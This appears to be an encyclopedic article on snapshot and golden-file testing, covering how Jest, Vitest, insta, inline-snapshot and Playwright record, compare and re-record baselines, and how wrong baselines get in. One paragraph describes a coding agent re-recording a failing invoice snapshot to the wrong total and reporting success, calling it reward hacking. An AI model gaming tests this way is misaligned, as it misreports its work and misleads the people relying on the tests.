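# Snapshot and golden-file tests re-recorded to match incorrect output

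## What a snapshot test checks and what it leaves to a person

A snapshot test, also known by the older name "golden-file test", is an automated test that compares a program's current output with output stored from an earlier run. The stored output, called the baseline, may be text, an image or a compiler message. The test passes if the two outputs match; otherwise it fails and shows the difference.

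Snapshot tools include a command that re-records the baseline, replacing it with the program's current output. Developers need this command because correct output changes as software changes. But if a developer runs it when the output is wrong, it saves the defect as the expected result, and the test that caught the defect starts to pass.

### Assertions and baselines

An automated test is a short program that runs part of a larger program on a known input and reports whether the result was acceptable. Developers collect hundreds or thousands of these tests and run them after each edit, mostly to catch regressions, which are unintended changes that break previously correct behaviour.

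Every such test needs a way to decide what is acceptable, which researchers call the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. It formally defines an oracle as a partial function that takes a record of what the tester did to the program and what came back, and returns true or false. "Partial" means that the function may return no verdict for many inputs.

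In an ordinary test the oracle is an assertion, a line in which a person states the expected value. Take a function that prints the total on an invoice. The order comes to 100.00 and the customer has a 10% discount, so a developer works out that the total should be 90.00 and writes that number into the test. In the notation of Jest, a popular testing tool for JavaScript, the line might look like this:

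```
expect(invoiceTotal(order)).toBe("90.00");
```

The 90.00 comes from the developer's understanding of the discount. If the function prints something else, either the code or that understanding is wrong, and somebody has to find out which.

The snapshot version of the test has no number in it:

```
expect(invoiceTotal(order)).toMatchSnapshot();
```

On the first run, Jest has no saved output to compare with, so it writes whatever the function printed into a file and passes the test. If the function is correct, the file holds 90.00, the same figure as in the assertion, but nobody had to calculate it. If the function had printed 900.00 instead, Jest would have stored that and the test would still have passed. Kent Beck, in *Snapshot Testing*, describes the method as automating what programmers already did by hand when they wrote the input half of a test, copied the actual result, and pasted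 it in as the expected one.

*Snapshot Testing For the Masses* (2024), a post from the database company TigerBeetle, defines a snapshot as a "known good value", then demonstrates a test that starts out empty and fills itself in from the current code. The definition leaves out a step, because that value only records what the program did at the time and is known to be good only once someone has checked it. Jest's manual, *Snapshot Testing*, tells users to review snapshot files as they would any other code change. A baseline that a competent person has read and agreed with is as trustworthy as an assertion.

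### Two answers to a failure

Some months later a developer edits the invoice code for an unrelated reason and by accident applies the discount twice. The first application takes 100.00 down to 90.00, and the second takes 90.00 down to 81.00. The snapshot test fails and shows the old line against the new one:

```
- 90.00
+ 81.00
```

So far the test has worked correctly. The developer, who expected some snapshots to change, runs the update command, which replaces the stored 90.00 with 81.00. Every test passes on the next run. The shop now undercharges each of these customers by 9.00, and the test will keep passing until that changes.

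Now suppose the shop has decided to give returning customers a second 10% off the reduced price, and the developer makes the same edit on purpose. The total drops to 81.00, the test fails with the same two lines, and the developer runs the same command. This time the new baseline is right, and keeping the old one would have been a mistake. The code, the displayed difference and the resulting file are identical in both cases, and none of them contains the pricing policy that determines which baseline is right.

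The central limit of snapshot testing is that it detects differences between before and after without verifying that the current state is correct, as Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, a study of JavaScript projects. It does not verify the earlier state either. When the old and new outputs differ, either one or both may be wrong.

A developer therefore has two legitimate ways to respond to a failing snapshot. If the change was unintended, they fix the code so that its output matches the baseline again. If the change was intended and the new output is correct, they re-record the snapshot. The Jest manual gives the same two options and warns that when both kinds of failure occur together, the bugs should be fixed before regenerating, or the new snapshots will contain the buggy behaviour.

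A *wrong baseline* contains output the program should not produce, such as the unwanted 81.00. A *silent baseline update* is a re-recording that enters the code base without anyone judging whether the new output is right. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the developer who added the returning-customer discount had run the command without reading the difference, the update would have been silent, but the baseline would still have been correct by luck. A person can also study a difference carefully and still approve the wrong number.

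Barr and colleagues compare a real oracle *D* with a ground truth *G*, an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable (*D(a)* implies *G(a)*), and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable (*G(a)* implies *D(a)*). For this one order, under the original policy, a baseline of 90.00 is both sound and complete. The mistaken update makes the test unsound, because it accepts 81.00, which *G* rejects, and incomplete, because it rejects 90.00, which *G* accepts.

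Barr and colleagues also write that regression testing rests on an implicit assumption that the previous version of a program can serve as the oracle for existing functionality. Whether that holds depends on the kind of change. When developers fix a defect, the desired behaviour stays the same, so the old oracle can carry over to the new version. When they add a feature, they keep the old oracle and extend it to cover the new behaviour. When the requirements themselves change, the new oracle must contradict the old one on at least one input. The returning-customer discount changed the requirements, because the same order now has a different correct total. The accidental double discount did not change them, so the old oracle should have been kept.

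A baseline records what the program did, whether or not anyone intended it. If the file already contains 81.00 and a developer fixes the discount, the program prints 90.00 and the snapshot test fails. Re-recording is then correct, even though no requirement has changed. An unchanged policy therefore doesn't show that the baseline is right, and the developer still has to know what the total should be.

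### Where the method came from

Comparing output with a stored reference was already an established idea in the 1980s. *A torture test for TEX* (Knuth, 1984) provided a deliberately convoluted input for Knuth's typesetting system TeX, together with the outputs it should give. Any program that claimed to implement TeX had to produce those outputs from that input. Because Knuth had designed the language, there was little doubt that a meaningful mismatch was a fault in the new program rather than in the reference.

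Programmers who inherit old code have no such authority to consult. Feathers (2002) wrote that quite literally no one "knows" whether such code is correct. His response was the characterization test, which records what a piece of code actually does so that people can change it without unknowingly altering its behaviour. *Characterization Testing* demonstrates the procedure on a short function that seems to strip HTML-like tags out of text, with logic Feathers calls ad hoc and probably broken. He writes a test named "x" with null as a dummy expected value. The test fails, and the failure message shows what the function returned. He pastes that value into the test and gives the test a proper name.

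Feathers concedes that this feels like cheating, but argues that the test was never about correctness. Later in the essay, he feeds the function an empty pair of angle brackets and gets back an empty string. He says that whether this is a bug depends on the context, and that it is often best to leave the test in place until someone has decided. He argues that once a system is in production, "in a way, it becomes its own specification," and recalls fixing a bug early in his career, then hearing complaints from users who had come to depend on it.

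Other programmers scaled the idea up under the name "golden master". Codurance's *Testing legacy code with Golden Master* (2012) recommends generating a few thousand random inputs from a fixed seed, recording all the outputs before touching the code, and comparing after every edit. If the outputs match, the programmer keeps going; if they don't, the programmer reverts the edit. Reverting is always the right response here because the programmer is refactoring, i.e. reorganising the code without changing what it does, so any difference is a mistake. A failure becomes ambiguous when a team keeps running the same kind of test while it adds features and changes policies.

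Approval testing was an attempt to work with that ambiguity. Llewellyn Falco created the Approval Tests library, which Santos, in *Approval Tests by Llewellyn Falco*, traces to the golden master idea. By the time of Herding Code's 2011 podcast interview, *Llewellyn Falco on Approval Tests*, the library supported .NET, Java, Ruby and PHP. Bache and Rößler's *Approval Testing* describes the aim as removing explicit assertions and instead managing changes in the system's behaviour. The name fits because a person's approval is part of the method. The trading firm Jane Street arrived at much the same design, which it calls "expect tests", and its *The Joy of Expect Tests* credits the test format of the version-control system Mercurial as the inspiration.

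Facebook did much to popularize the word "snapshot" for these tests. Jest (2016) introduced snapshot tests on 27 July 2016, in version 14.0, for user interfaces built with Facebook's React library. Facebook already had a system for its native apps that took screenshots of interface components and compared them with recorded ones. The Jest team wanted the same for the web without the slowness and random failures of tests that drive a real browser, so Jest stored a text description of the component instead of an image. The team was responding to engineers who had said that writing a test took longer than writing the component, and many of whom had stopped writing tests altogether. The engineers said they only wanted to make sure that their components did not change unexpectedly.

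In the October release notes for version 16.0, the Jest team endorsed a user's advice that snapshots complement conventional tests rather than replace them, and that they are more useful with a healthy code review process (Jest, 2016). Snapshot testing became fairly common, and Fujita and colleagues found it in 340 of 1,355 popular JavaScript projects that used Jest, about a quarter.

### Why developers use it

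Beck, a programmer best known for promoting test-driven development, lists 12 desirable properties of tests, which he calls the test desiderata. He does not think any one style of test can have all of them. His scores for snapshot testing on these properties are one experienced practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but they explain its appeal well.

Beck gives snapshot tests his highest marks on two properties. They are *behavioral*, meaning that a change in what the code does causes a failure, and *writable*, meaning that they take little effort to produce. He says they are strongest on writability, because a programmer who half knows that a test is needed, and is reluctant to spend time on it, gets some kind of test quickly. He also rates them as fully automated. He expects them to be fast and to run independently of one another, and they are deterministic if the code is.

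His other verdicts are conditional. Whether a snapshot test is readable depends on how complicated the stored result is. Whether it is specific, so that a failure points to a particular fault, depends on how much code the test runs. He has seen snapshot tests that compared an entire large object when most of it was irrelevant to the behaviour being tested, and such tests fail for unrelated reasons. With enough well-chosen snapshots, the tests can be predictive, meaning that a passing run is a good sign that the code is safe to release.

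Beck's reservation about snapshots concerns whether they are *inspiring*, meaning that they give the programmer confidence. He would not rely on snapshots alone for that, because he likes to calculate the expected value by hand. Doing so forces him to think the problem through in two independent ways, and he trusts the code more if both give the same answer. In the invoice example, the second way is working out 90.00 on paper. A snapshot test saves time by skipping this step, which is harmless only if someone makes up for it when reading the output.

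Other enthusiasts mostly praise the effort that snapshot tests save. Jane Street's post describes how tedious even the simplest assertions are to write, and developers in Fujita and colleagues' survey mentioned ease of implementation more often than any other benefit. In *Underusing Snapshot Testing*, the programmer who blogs as matklad (2025) prefers to test with randomly generated inputs and writes a snapshot test where he cannot.

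Re-recording a snapshot takes as little effort as recording it, and both people and coding agents can do it. A coding agent is a language-model system that completes tasks by editing files and running commands in a repository, where a project's files are stored. An agent told to fix the failing invoice test could store 81.00 and report success. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure, such as passing tests, without doing what the measure stands for. If the agent's task was to add the returning-customer discount, storing 81.00 would be part of doing the job properly.

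## How text snapshots are recorded, compared and rewritten

Jest records a baseline, compares later output with it, and rewrites it when a user asks. The Jest manual, now at version 30, documents this cycle, and newer JavaScript tools follow it closely.

### Recording and comparing

Suppose the invoice code returns a small record instead of a single total, and a test takes a snapshot of that record:

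```
test("discounted invoice", () => {
  expect(invoice(order)).toMatchSnapshot();
});
```

A baseline is text, so Jest first has to turn the record into text, which programmers call serializing it. A formatting library named pretty-format puts each field on its own line, to make the result readable in code review. Jest then saves the text in a file whose name ends in `.snap`, in a folder beside the test. The entry looks like this:

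```
exports[`discounted invoice 1`] = `
{
  "discount": "10%",
  "subtotal": "100.00",
  "total": "90.00",
}
`;
```

The first line holds the key, which consists of the test's name and a counter. A second snapshot in the same test would get the number 2. On the next run Jest serializes the record again, looks up the entry under that key and compares the two texts. If the code now applies the discount twice, the test fails and prints the difference:

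```
- Snapshot  - 1
+ Received  + 1

  {
    "discount": "10%",
    "subtotal": "100.00",
-   "total": "90.00",
+   "total": "81.00",
  }
```

Vitest, a newer JavaScript testing tool, works the same way. According to its tutorial, it compares snapshots character by character, so any difference fails the test, whether it is a stray space or a wrong total.

This strict comparison fails on fields that change on every run, such as dates and random identifiers. A developer can give Jest a property matcher for these fields, which is a rule like "any date". Jest checks the field against the rule and stores `Any<Date>` in the baseline instead of the value. It still compares the other fields exactly.

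Jest can also keep the baseline inside the test's own source code, as an inline snapshot. The developer writes `toMatchInlineSnapshot()` with nothing between the parentheses, and on the first run Jest edits the source file to fill them in:

```
expect(invoice(order).total).toMatchInlineSnapshot(`"90.00"`);
```

An inline snapshot passes and fails under the same conditions as one in a `.snap` file, but a person reads it in the test code instead of a separate file. Fujita and colleagues describe a test that drags a slider on a page. The snapshot of the whole component takes up 252 lines of a `.snap` file, including styling rules and table markup. In the inline version, the developer recorded only the slider's left position, one short string next to the code that moves the slider.

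### When there is no baseline

Jest automatically passes a new test, and it does the same after someone deletes the stored snapshots. Fujita and colleagues point out that Jest then saves new snapshots without verifying anything.

Renaming a test has this effect too, because Jest finds baselines by test name. If a developer renames "discounted invoice" to "invoice with discount", the old entry stays in the file without a matching test. Vitest's *Snapshot* calls such an entry obsolete. The renamed test has no entry yet, so Jest records whatever the code now prints. If the same edit introduced the double discount, the new entry contains 81.00, and the test passes on its first run under the new name.

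Most teams also run their tests on a server whenever somebody proposes a change, a practice known as continuous integration (CI). Automatic recording would be harmful there because the server starts each run from a fresh copy of the repository. If the developer forgot to commit the baseline, the tool would record a new one on every run and pass the test without comparing the output to anything.

Since version 20, Jest has not written new snapshots in CI unless explicitly told to in the command. The `--ci` option controls this behavior. When it is on, a test without a baseline fails and the developer has to run Jest with the update flag, according to Jest's command-line reference. Developers don't normally need to type `--ci`, because Jest's help text describes it as on by default in most popular CI environments.

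cpojer (2017), the developer who made the change, merged it in early May. Two weeks later a user complained that they now got the error "New snapshot was not written" on their CI service and couldn't get rid of it. cpojer answered that the user was apparently not adding the snapshot files to CI, "and therefore using snapshots wrongly". If so, the user's snapshot tests had been passing on the server with no baseline to compare against.

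The `--ci` setting changes only what happens when a baseline is missing. With or without it, a test fails if the baseline differs from the current output. The setting does not make baselines read-only, because the update flag overrides it. A CI job whose command includes that flag will rewrite the server's copy of the baselines and pass regardless of the output.

### What the update command rewrites

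The update flag is `--updateSnapshot`, or `-u` for short. According to Jest's reference, it will "re-record every snapshot that fails during this test run". Without a filter, it performs a *blanket update*, re-recording every failing snapshot with one command. The same run also deletes obsolete entries. Vitest's *update* and Rstest's *update* document this clean-up for their own `-u` flags (Rstest is another JavaScript tool with Jest-like snapshots).

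`jest -u` updates the baselines of all failing snapshot tests, which may include tests the developer wasn't thinking about. Suppose the developer deliberately adds a currency field to every invoice, and 40 snapshots fail. In one of them, the total has also changed incorrectly from 90.00 to 81.00. Running `jest -u` adds the new field to all 40 baselines and also saves the wrong total in one of them.

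A developer can narrow the command with `--testNamePattern`, or `-t`:

```
jest -u -t "discounted invoice"
```

Jest then runs and re-records only the tests whose full names match the pattern. A test's full name includes the names of any groups it belongs to, so a loose pattern such as "invoice" would also match every test in a group called "invoice emails". Jest still updates the snapshots of matching tests unconditionally.

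Jest also has an interactive mode, which developers open from watch mode, where tests rerun as files change. It shows the failed output one test at a time, and the developer either updates the snapshot or skips it. A skipped test keeps its old baseline and continues to fail. A developer in a hurry can still update every snapshot without checking it, but the incorrect output will at least have been on the screen. Pressing `u` in ordinary watch mode updates all the failed snapshots without this review. Vitest has the same key, and its tutorial warns that it is easy to accept broken output by "blindly pressing `u`".

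### How a wrong baseline gets in, and what trace it leaves

Version control stores a project's history as a series of commits, each a set of file changes with a short message. Anyone can later display a commit as removed and added lines, which show what the files contained before and after the change. The lines don't show which command produced the change or whether anyone read the result, which limits what a reviewer can learn about a baseline from its history.

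When a developer records faulty output for the first time, the commit contains only added lines. The reviewer has no earlier value to compare with, so they have to work out whether 81.00 is right from the order and the pricing policy. If a developer renames a test and runs `-u`, the commit removes the old entry and adds the new one, and a careful reviewer can compare them. Without `-u`, the obsolete entry stays in the file and the new one looks like the baseline of a new test.

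A blanket update leaves pairs of old and new lines, often a great many. The commit *chore(internal): update test snapshots* (2024) touched 27 files, adding 970 lines and removing 973, and its message contains no explanation beyond the title. Nothing suggests that any of those baselines was wrong, but a wrong one would look like the others, and the commit has no explanation that a reader could check it against.

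The *test* commit in Ruff, a Python code checker, is a bulk update with a much better trace. Its author wrote that all the changes should come from whitespace at the ends of lines, that the old whitespace seemed to be an artefact of how the program displayed its results, and that snapshots with other changes would go into separate commits, about one for each kind of change. The author admitted to checking only a sample, but a reviewer can test the whitespace claim by setting the comparison tool to ignore whitespace and seeing whether any differences remain. The update was hardly silent, because the author had judged the changes as a class and gave reasons for that judgment.

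A developer can also re-record snapshots without the update command by deleting the `.snap` file and running the tests again, so that Jest writes a new one from the current output. *Snapshots*, a documentation page for the shell-script testing tool bashunit, gives this method as the way to update a snapshot. If the deletion and the new file go into the same commit, version control compares only the old and new versions and shows an ordinary edit, as it would after `jest -u`. If they go into separate commits, the second looks like a first recording. A team rule against running `-u` would therefore not prevent anyone from re-recording a snapshot, and searching command logs for the flag would miss some cases.

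Merging can also record incorrect output in a snapshot. When two developers change the same entry on separate branches, version control marks a conflict in the `.snap` file. According to the Jest manual, they can resolve the conflict by hand or let Jest update the file and then inspect the result. Letting Jest update the file records the output of the combined code, which neither developer may have seen. If one branch contained the intended second discount and the other an accidental one, the merged baseline could hold a total that appears on neither branch.

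Finally, a `.snap` file is plain text, so anyone can change 90.00 to 81.00 in an editor. The commit would again be indistinguishable from one made with `-u`. Unlike the other routes, hand editing allows the new text to differ from what the program currently prints. A developer who knows that returning customers should now pay 81.00 can type that number in first and then change the code until the test passes, using the baseline as an assertion. According to the manual, writing snapshot files by hand is possible but "usually not approachable", which is surely true for 252 lines of markup.

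An edit can also weaken a baseline without putting a wrong value in it. In bashunit, the token `::ignore::` in a snapshot file matches any text. Vitest has an experimental feature for custom comparisons, and in its documentation's example, a person can replace a stored score with a pattern that accepts any digits. Later updates keep the pattern. Both serve the same purpose as Jest's property matchers and are harmless on a timestamp. On an invoice total, a placeholder would let both 90.00 and 81.00 pass, and a reviewer would see no suspicious number in the commit that introduced it.

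### Vitest: three named modes

Vitest's developers describe its snapshots as almost compatible with Jest's, and the commands are nearly the same. Vitest has three modes for writing snapshots. In `all` mode, it updates every changed snapshot and deletes obsolete ones. In `new` mode, it records missing baselines but leaves existing ones alone. In `none` mode, it writes nothing. The default is `new` for local runs and `none` for CI runs.

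The `none` mode also fails the run if it finds an obsolete entry, so a changed value is harder to miss when a test is renamed. The developer who renamed "discounted invoice" has to remove the old entry before the CI run will pass, and the commit then shows 90.00 removed under one name and 81.00 added under another. Someone still has to notice the difference. By default, Rstest keeps obsolete entries and fails in CI only on missing or changed ones.

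### insta: new output waits for a decision

In the JavaScript tools, the update command replaces the baseline immediately, so any review happens before or after the update. Insta, a snapshot library for Rust, first stores the new output separately. When the output doesn't match the snapshot, the test fails, and by default Insta leaves the existing `.snap` file unchanged and writes the new output to a `.snap.new` file beside it. For inline snapshots, it uses a `.pending-snap` file in the same way.

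The developer then runs `cargo insta review`, a companion program that shows each pending change in turn. According to Insta's command documentation, pressing `a` accepts the change, `r` rejects it, and `s` skips it, leaving the pending file in place.

insta puts first recordings through the same stage, and this is its biggest difference from Jest. A new test fails because it has no baseline, and the proposed baseline waits with the others. The documentation recommends running the tests once, letting them fail, and checking whether the result is okay. If the invoice function printed 900.00 on its first run, the test would fail and somebody would have to approve that figure before it became the baseline.

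Developers can still give that approval carelessly, and insta has several ways to approve changes in bulk. `cargo insta accept` accepts every pending change without showing any of them, and `cargo insta test --accept` runs the tests and then accepts every change. Setting the variable `INSTA_UPDATE` to `always` makes the library write straight into the `.snap` files, which the documentation describes as "bypassing review". Insta's *Changelog* records that version 1.43.0 added a key, capital `A`, to accept everything from inside the review screen. Most of these options have legitimate uses. If a developer intentionally changes a common heading and sees the same one-line change in each of the first ten differences, there is little to gain from reading the other two hundred separately. An accepted baseline does not show which of these methods was used to accept it.

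According to the changelog, `cargo insta review` in version 1.43.0 refused to run without a terminal and printed an explanation. Version 1.44.0 added a form of the command that works without a terminal, but only when the caller names a particular snapshot. The entry lists language models, CI pipelines and scripts as the intended users, which can also still use `accept`.

Since version 1.44.2, when insta finds merge conflict markers in a snapshot file, it treats the baseline as missing and creates a new pending snapshot. The combined output that could end up in a Jest baseline during a merge therefore goes into insta's review queue.

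### inline-snapshot: sorting changes by what they alter

Some baseline changes come from the snapshot tool rather than the program under test. Jest 29 stopped printing `Object` and `Array` before brackets in snapshots by default, which changed the text of many baselines but not the underlying values. On a smaller scale, insta 1.41.0 added a line of metadata to snapshot files, and 1.42.0 removed it after complaints that it cluttered diffs. Blanket updates are reasonable after changes like these, but they can hide errors, because a reviewer can easily miss one changed total among hundreds of changed brackets.

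inline-snapshot, a Python library by Frank Hoffmann, addresses this by sorting changes into categories that a developer can approve separately. Willison, in *inline-snapshot*, gives a compact example. The developer writes a test with an empty snapshot:

```
assert 1548 * 18489 == snapshot()
```

When the tests run with `--inline-snapshot=create`, the library edits the source file so that the line ends in `snapshot(28620972)`. If the code later changes, the developer can update the expected value with `--inline-snapshot=fix`.

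inline-snapshot's *Categories* defines four kinds of change. "Create" fills in a snapshot that has no value yet. "Fix" replaces a value because the comparison no longer holds. "Update" changes only how the code writes a value, for example `5` where it used to have `4 + 1`. This category is possible because the library compares Python values, where Jest compares strings, so it can establish that the two expressions are equal before it offers the change. "Trim" removes parts of a snapshot that no test needs any more, or tightens a limit.

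According to the documentation, only fixes change the value of a snapshot. Hoffmann says the categories are meant to keep the number of fixes small so that people can review them carefully. In the invoice example, a cosmetic change to 40 snapshots would fall under "update", and the change from 90.00 to 81.00 would be the only one under "fix".

Trimming can also change a stored number. If a test asserts that a result is at most 5 and the result is 2, trimming lowers the limit to 2. This makes the test stricter, but the documentation warns that trimming can go wrong when several tests share a snapshot and the developer runs only one of them.

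The other exception matters more for wrong baselines. A developer can replace an expected value with three dots and rerun the tests, and the library will fill in the current output. This is like deleting a snapshot and rerunning the tests, but for a single value. inline-snapshot's *Changelog* shows that this counted as a fix until version 0.20.0, in February 2025, and has counted as a create since then, so the changed value is no longer in the category that people are supposed to read closely. inline-snapshot's *configuration.md* recommends this method as a safer alternative to applying fixes every time the developer presses the "run test" button. It is safer in that respect because the developer has to choose each value deliberately. A reviewer reading the commit afterwards sees one number replaced by another, whichever category the library used.

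By default, in an interactive terminal, inline-snapshot creates missing values automatically and asks before making any other change. Its *Pytest* page shows that pressing Enter at a prompt without typing anything means "no". Since version 0.20.7, a test whose snapshot comparison failed ends in an error even if the same run created or fixed the value, and the developer has to run it again to see it pass.

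inline-snapshot turns off automatically in CI. `snapshot(x)` then returns `x`, so the line becomes an ordinary Python comparison between the program's result and a number in the source code.

### Defaults compared

| Tool | No baseline, local run | Output differs, local run | Command to re-record | Default in CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jest | Writes one and passes | Fails | `jest -u` | Writes nothing; fails on missing or changed baselines |
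| Vitest | Writes one and passes | Fails | `vitest -u` | As Jest, and also fails on obsolete entries |
| Rstest | Writes one and passes | Fails | `npx rstest -u` | Fails on missing or changed baselines; keeps obsolete ones |
| Insta | Fails and writes a pending file | Fails and writes a pending file | `cargo insta review` or `cargo insta accept` | Compares without writing |
| inline-snapshot | Fills in the value and reports an error | Reports an error and asks, with "no" as the default | `pytest --inline-snapshot=fix` | Plain comparison, with snapshot features off |

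All five tools avoid writing baselines in CI by default, but an explicit instruction can override that. Jest and Rstest still update baselines in CI when given the update flag. In version 1.48.0, insta's developers changed `cargo insta test` so that `--accept` overrides the CI setting. inline-snapshot's command-line flags stopped working in CI for a while in 2025, which Hoffmann treated as a bug and fixed in version 0.23.1. Whether a CI server only compares baselines or also rewrites them therefore depends on the command in the project's CI configuration, a file in the repository that a commit can change.

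## Screenshot baselines for user-interface components

A stylesheet edit can recolour a button or push it off the page without changing the component's markup, so a text snapshot of that markup still matches. Vitest's *Visual regression testing* gives the example of a button that still submits its form but has turned hot pink. A screenshot test catches such faults by comparing the rendered component with a baseline image.

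### From component to comparison

Companies often build their pages from a component library, a shared collection of buttons, menus and forms. In Storybook, a popular tool for developing these libraries, a developer writes a "story" for each state of a component, such as a button that is ready, disabled or loading. A screenshot tool renders each story in a browser, compares its pixels with the stored image, and reports any difference above a set tolerance. The hosted service Argos captures every story automatically, according to its *Overview*, so a new story gets a screenshot test without anyone writing one.

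As with text, a person then decides whether the change was intended. Storybook's *Visual Testing Handbook* gives the example of a list of comments that now has red borders.

Playwright, Microsoft's browser-testing tool, makes the comparison inside an ordinary test:

```
test("invoice page", async ({ page }) => {
  await page.goto("http://localhost:3000/invoice");
  await expect(page).toHaveScreenshot("invoice.png");
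});
```

As Playwright's *PageAssertions* explains, `toHaveScreenshot` keeps taking screenshots until two in a row are identical, then compares the last one with the baseline. This avoids capturing a page that is still loading. By default, it also stops animations and hides the blinking text cursor.

Playwright has no baseline on the first run, so it reports an error and saves the image as the baseline for later runs, according to Playwright's *视觉比较*, a bilingual copy of its guide to visual comparisons. The developer learns from the error that a new baseline exists, but the next run can pass even if nobody has opened the image.

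Playwright's *TestConfig* documents four update modes:

| Mode | No baseline | Image does not match | Image matches within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `all` | Creates one | Replaces the baseline | Replaces the baseline |
| `changed` | Creates one | Replaces the baseline | Keeps the baseline |
| `missing` (default) | Creates one | Keeps the baseline and fails | Keeps the baseline |
| `none` | Creates nothing | Keeps the baseline and fails | Keeps the baseline |

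According to Playwright, the command `npx playwright test --update-snapshots` uses `changed` unless the developer names another mode. Under the `none` setting, tests compare baselines but never write them. However, Playwright's *Command line* notes that command-line options take priority over the configuration file, so a developer can still override a `none` setting there.

### How much difference passes

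Playwright has two kinds of tolerance. The first, `threshold`, sets how different two colours must be before a pixel counts as changed, from 0 (strict) to 1 (lax), with a default of 0.2. The second sets how many changed pixels the test accepts, either as a number (`maxDiffPixels`) or as a share of the image (`maxDiffPixelRatio`). Neither pixel limit is set by default, so one changed pixel fails the test.

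Suppose an invoice page has a "Pay now" button and its screenshot measures 1280 by 720 pixels, or 921,600 pixels. The team sets `maxDiffPixelRatio` to 0.01 (1%), as the monitoring company Hyperping does in its Playwright guide, so the test accepts up to 9,216 changed pixels. If the button's 90-by-30-pixel label disappears, at most 2,700 pixels change, or about 0.3% of the image. The test passes, and would still pass if three such labels disappeared together.

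The accidental double discount would also go undetected. When 90.00 becomes 81.00, two digits change. If each digit is 10 pixels wide and 16 high, at most 320 pixels differ.

In this example, nobody has re-recorded the baseline, which still shows the label and the right total, but the test accepts output that differs from it in ways that matter. Loosening the tolerance can therefore hide a defect as effectively as saving it in the baseline. Loosening it changes one number in the test or in the configuration shared by every test, instead of the image file that a re-recording would change.

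The tutorial *Visual comparison testing* raises `maxDiffPixels` to 1,000 to make a failing login-page test pass, then tells readers not to fix tests this way and to update the snapshot if the change was intended.

In the `changed` update mode, Playwright keeps the old image because the new one matched within the tolerance, and the missing label will cause a failure if someone later tightens the tolerance. In the `all` mode, Playwright replaces the old image even though the test passed, so the baseline loses its label too. Restoring the label would then change the same 2,700 pixels, and the test would still pass.

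A percentage threshold also allows more pixels to change in a larger image. Playwright can capture a whole scrolling page, and if that page is 1,280 by 5,000 pixels, a 1% threshold allows 64,000 pixels to change, enough for a 250 by 250 photograph to disappear without failing the test. In a 120 by 40 screenshot of a button, the same threshold allows only 48 pixels to change, and a missing label would almost certainly exceed that. Vitest's documentation includes a test that captures a single button, and Playwright can clip a screenshot to a chosen area.

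The colour threshold can hide a different fault, a slight change in shade across the whole button. If the change is smaller than the threshold, no pixel counts as changed, however strict the pixel allowance is.

Developers can also exclude part of a page from the comparison. Playwright can cover chosen elements with a solid pink box before it compares the images, or apply a stylesheet that hides them. As with placeholders in a text snapshot, hiding a clock is harmless, but hiding an invoice total would let a wrong total pass.

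### One edit, hundreds of images

Components share fonts, colours and spacing, so one intended change to a shared value can alter most of a library's baselines. A library of 80 components with five states each has 400 images, or 800 if each state is captured at both desktop and phone widths. If the designers choose a new font, every image with text changes. Extra space above a heading moves everything below it, and a pixel comparison counts the moved content as different even though it looks the same.

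The change may also come from outside the project. QuantEcon's *Visual regression testing (Playwright)* describes tests of an economics teaching project's website themes at desktop and phone sizes. Its list of causes for changed images includes a dependency update that makes mathematical formulas render differently.

Checking 800 images for ten seconds each would take more than two hours, which makes it tempting to update all the baselines at once. As with text, that update would save a defect in one image, such as a missing label, to its baseline along with the new font.

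Better displays can reduce the work of reviewing screenshot changes. Argos' *Review a build* describes a view that ignores content that has only moved and outlines each moved block instead. After a spacing change, this would make a missing label much easier to see. Argos also puts matching differences from several screenshots in one row, and a reviewer who accepts the row accepts them all. This should work well for a changed logo that appears on every page, but it probably helps less with a new font, because different words produce different patterns of changed pixels.

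### The same page on another machine

Images can also change when the code hasn't. According to Playwright, rendering can vary with factors including the operating system, its version and settings, the hardware, whether the machine is on battery or mains power, and whether the browser runs without a visible window. Vitest calls fonts "the big one" because Windows, macOS and Linux all draw text differently.

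Part of the reason is how systems smooth letters. Subpixel rendering uses the separate red, green and blue parts of each screen pixel to sharpen the edges of text, and font hinting adjusts letter shapes to fit the pixel grid. Argos recommends turning both off in the test browser and says this removes one of the most common causes of unstable screenshots.

By default, Playwright keeps a separate baseline for each browser and platform and includes both in the file name. A baseline made in Chromium on a Mac ends in `chromium-darwin.png` (Darwin is the system underneath macOS), so a test on a Linux server looks for a different file. If nobody has recorded that file, the test has no baseline to compare with, even though the developer has a good one on their own machine. Supporting three browsers on two operating systems would take up to six images for each component state, and an intended change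 would require re-recording all of them.

Many teams use one controlled environment instead. Hyperping advises creating baselines in the environment that runs the comparisons, usually Playwright's official Docker image, a packaged system that behaves the same way on different computers. Volto Light Theme's *Visual regression tests* describes how one web project stopped saving screenshots on developers' machines, where rendering could differ from CI, and now generates and compares them only in CI.

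This removes many false failures, but a baseline may then come from a machine nobody was watching. At JupyterGIS, a mapping project, a developer downloads the report from a failed CI run and copies the "actual" image over the stored one. The project's guide, *UI tests*, asks developers to check the changed images carefully before merging. It also suggests a plugin for the coding agent Claude Code with a command that updates screenshots from CI failures.

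### Who may approve an image

Hosted review services keep baselines and approvals outside the repository. CI uploads a set of screenshots, called a build, and the service displays changed images beside their baselines. A reviewer approves or rejects the changes on a web page, and the result appears as a check on the pull request. Argos' *Build modes* explains that the check blocks merging only if the team has made it mandatory.

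Whether someone can approve changes usually depends on their access to the project. Chromatic, a service from the company that maintains Storybook, copies permissions from the code repository, so anyone with write access can review. It also has a Reviewer role, and people with that role cannot approve their own changes. This restriction evidently does not cover everyone, because Chromatic tells teams that they cannot stop people from approving their own UI Review, its sign-off step for visual changes. A team that wants a second opinion can assign default reviewers and require their approval before merging.

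Argos decides who can review a change by role, and applies the same rule to the change's author. Reviewers can be owners, ordinary members or holders of the Billing role, which Argos' *Team members & roles* describes as suitable for a finance contact. One approval is enough unless another reviewer has an active rejection. A rejection blocks the build until that reviewer submits a new review or an administrator dismisses the rejection.

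These services keep a better record than a commit that replaces an image. Since January 2025, Argos has shown who reviewed each build and when. Reviewers can add a written summary when they approve a build, but Argos doesn't require one, so the record may not include a reason for the decision. It also cannot show whether the reviewer looked at every image. Sauce Labs lets a user accept all the snapshots in a build at once. Percy, a similar service owned by BrowserStack, lets users approve a build, a group of matching changes or an individual snapshot, according to BrowserStack's *Approval workflow*. Percy users cannot undo a snapshot approval.

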